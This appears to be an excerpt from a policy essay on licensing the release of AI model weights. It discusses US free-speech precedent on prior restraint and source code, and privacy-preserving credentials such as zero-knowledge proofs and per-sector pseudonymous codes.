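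Free-speech law could limit any licence for publishing model weights. American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In a 1965 film-censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and face prompt review by a judge. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, partly because programmers read such code to exchange ideas. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never issued a new ruling. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected, but accepted that national security might justify limits. Nobody reads billions of weights to learn an author's ideas, so weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code.

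Strong protection would stop a government from licensing only models that share its opinions. It could also stop a government from blocking the release of weights that help people build a biological weapon, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. If licensing decisions depended on tests for specific dangerous abilities, disregarded the views a model expresses and were quickly reviewed by a judge, most of the risk of political favouritism would be avoided. The tests would still have to be good enough to convince the judge.

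The last safeguard limits the information a gate collects. A bank that never had the names of an opposition group's donors, for example, cannot hand them over to the government. Kurz proposes that people take part in a system with as little as a contact address and prove more only when they do something with greater consequences. Those proofs can also reveal less. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a founder could prove that she is a real adult who is not under sanctions without giving her name.

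But investigators may need a name after a crime, and gatekeepers cannot share refusals unless they can recognise a returning applicant. Software can solve part of this by giving each person one code for all banks and a different code for all publishers. Banks could then recognise a fraudster they had already refused, and nobody could use the codes to link a bank account to a pamphlet. Bullock and colleagues also suggest rules for lifting privacy in defined circumstances, for instance through a body that holds the real names and releases one on a court's order. That body would be an obvious target for hackers and for any government that wanted the whole list.

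None of these techniques helps people if the state refuses them a credential. They also protect credential holders less if the issuer learns of each use, as China's police ministry could with the network identity. A credential that holders can present without contacting the issuer would avoid this tracking.
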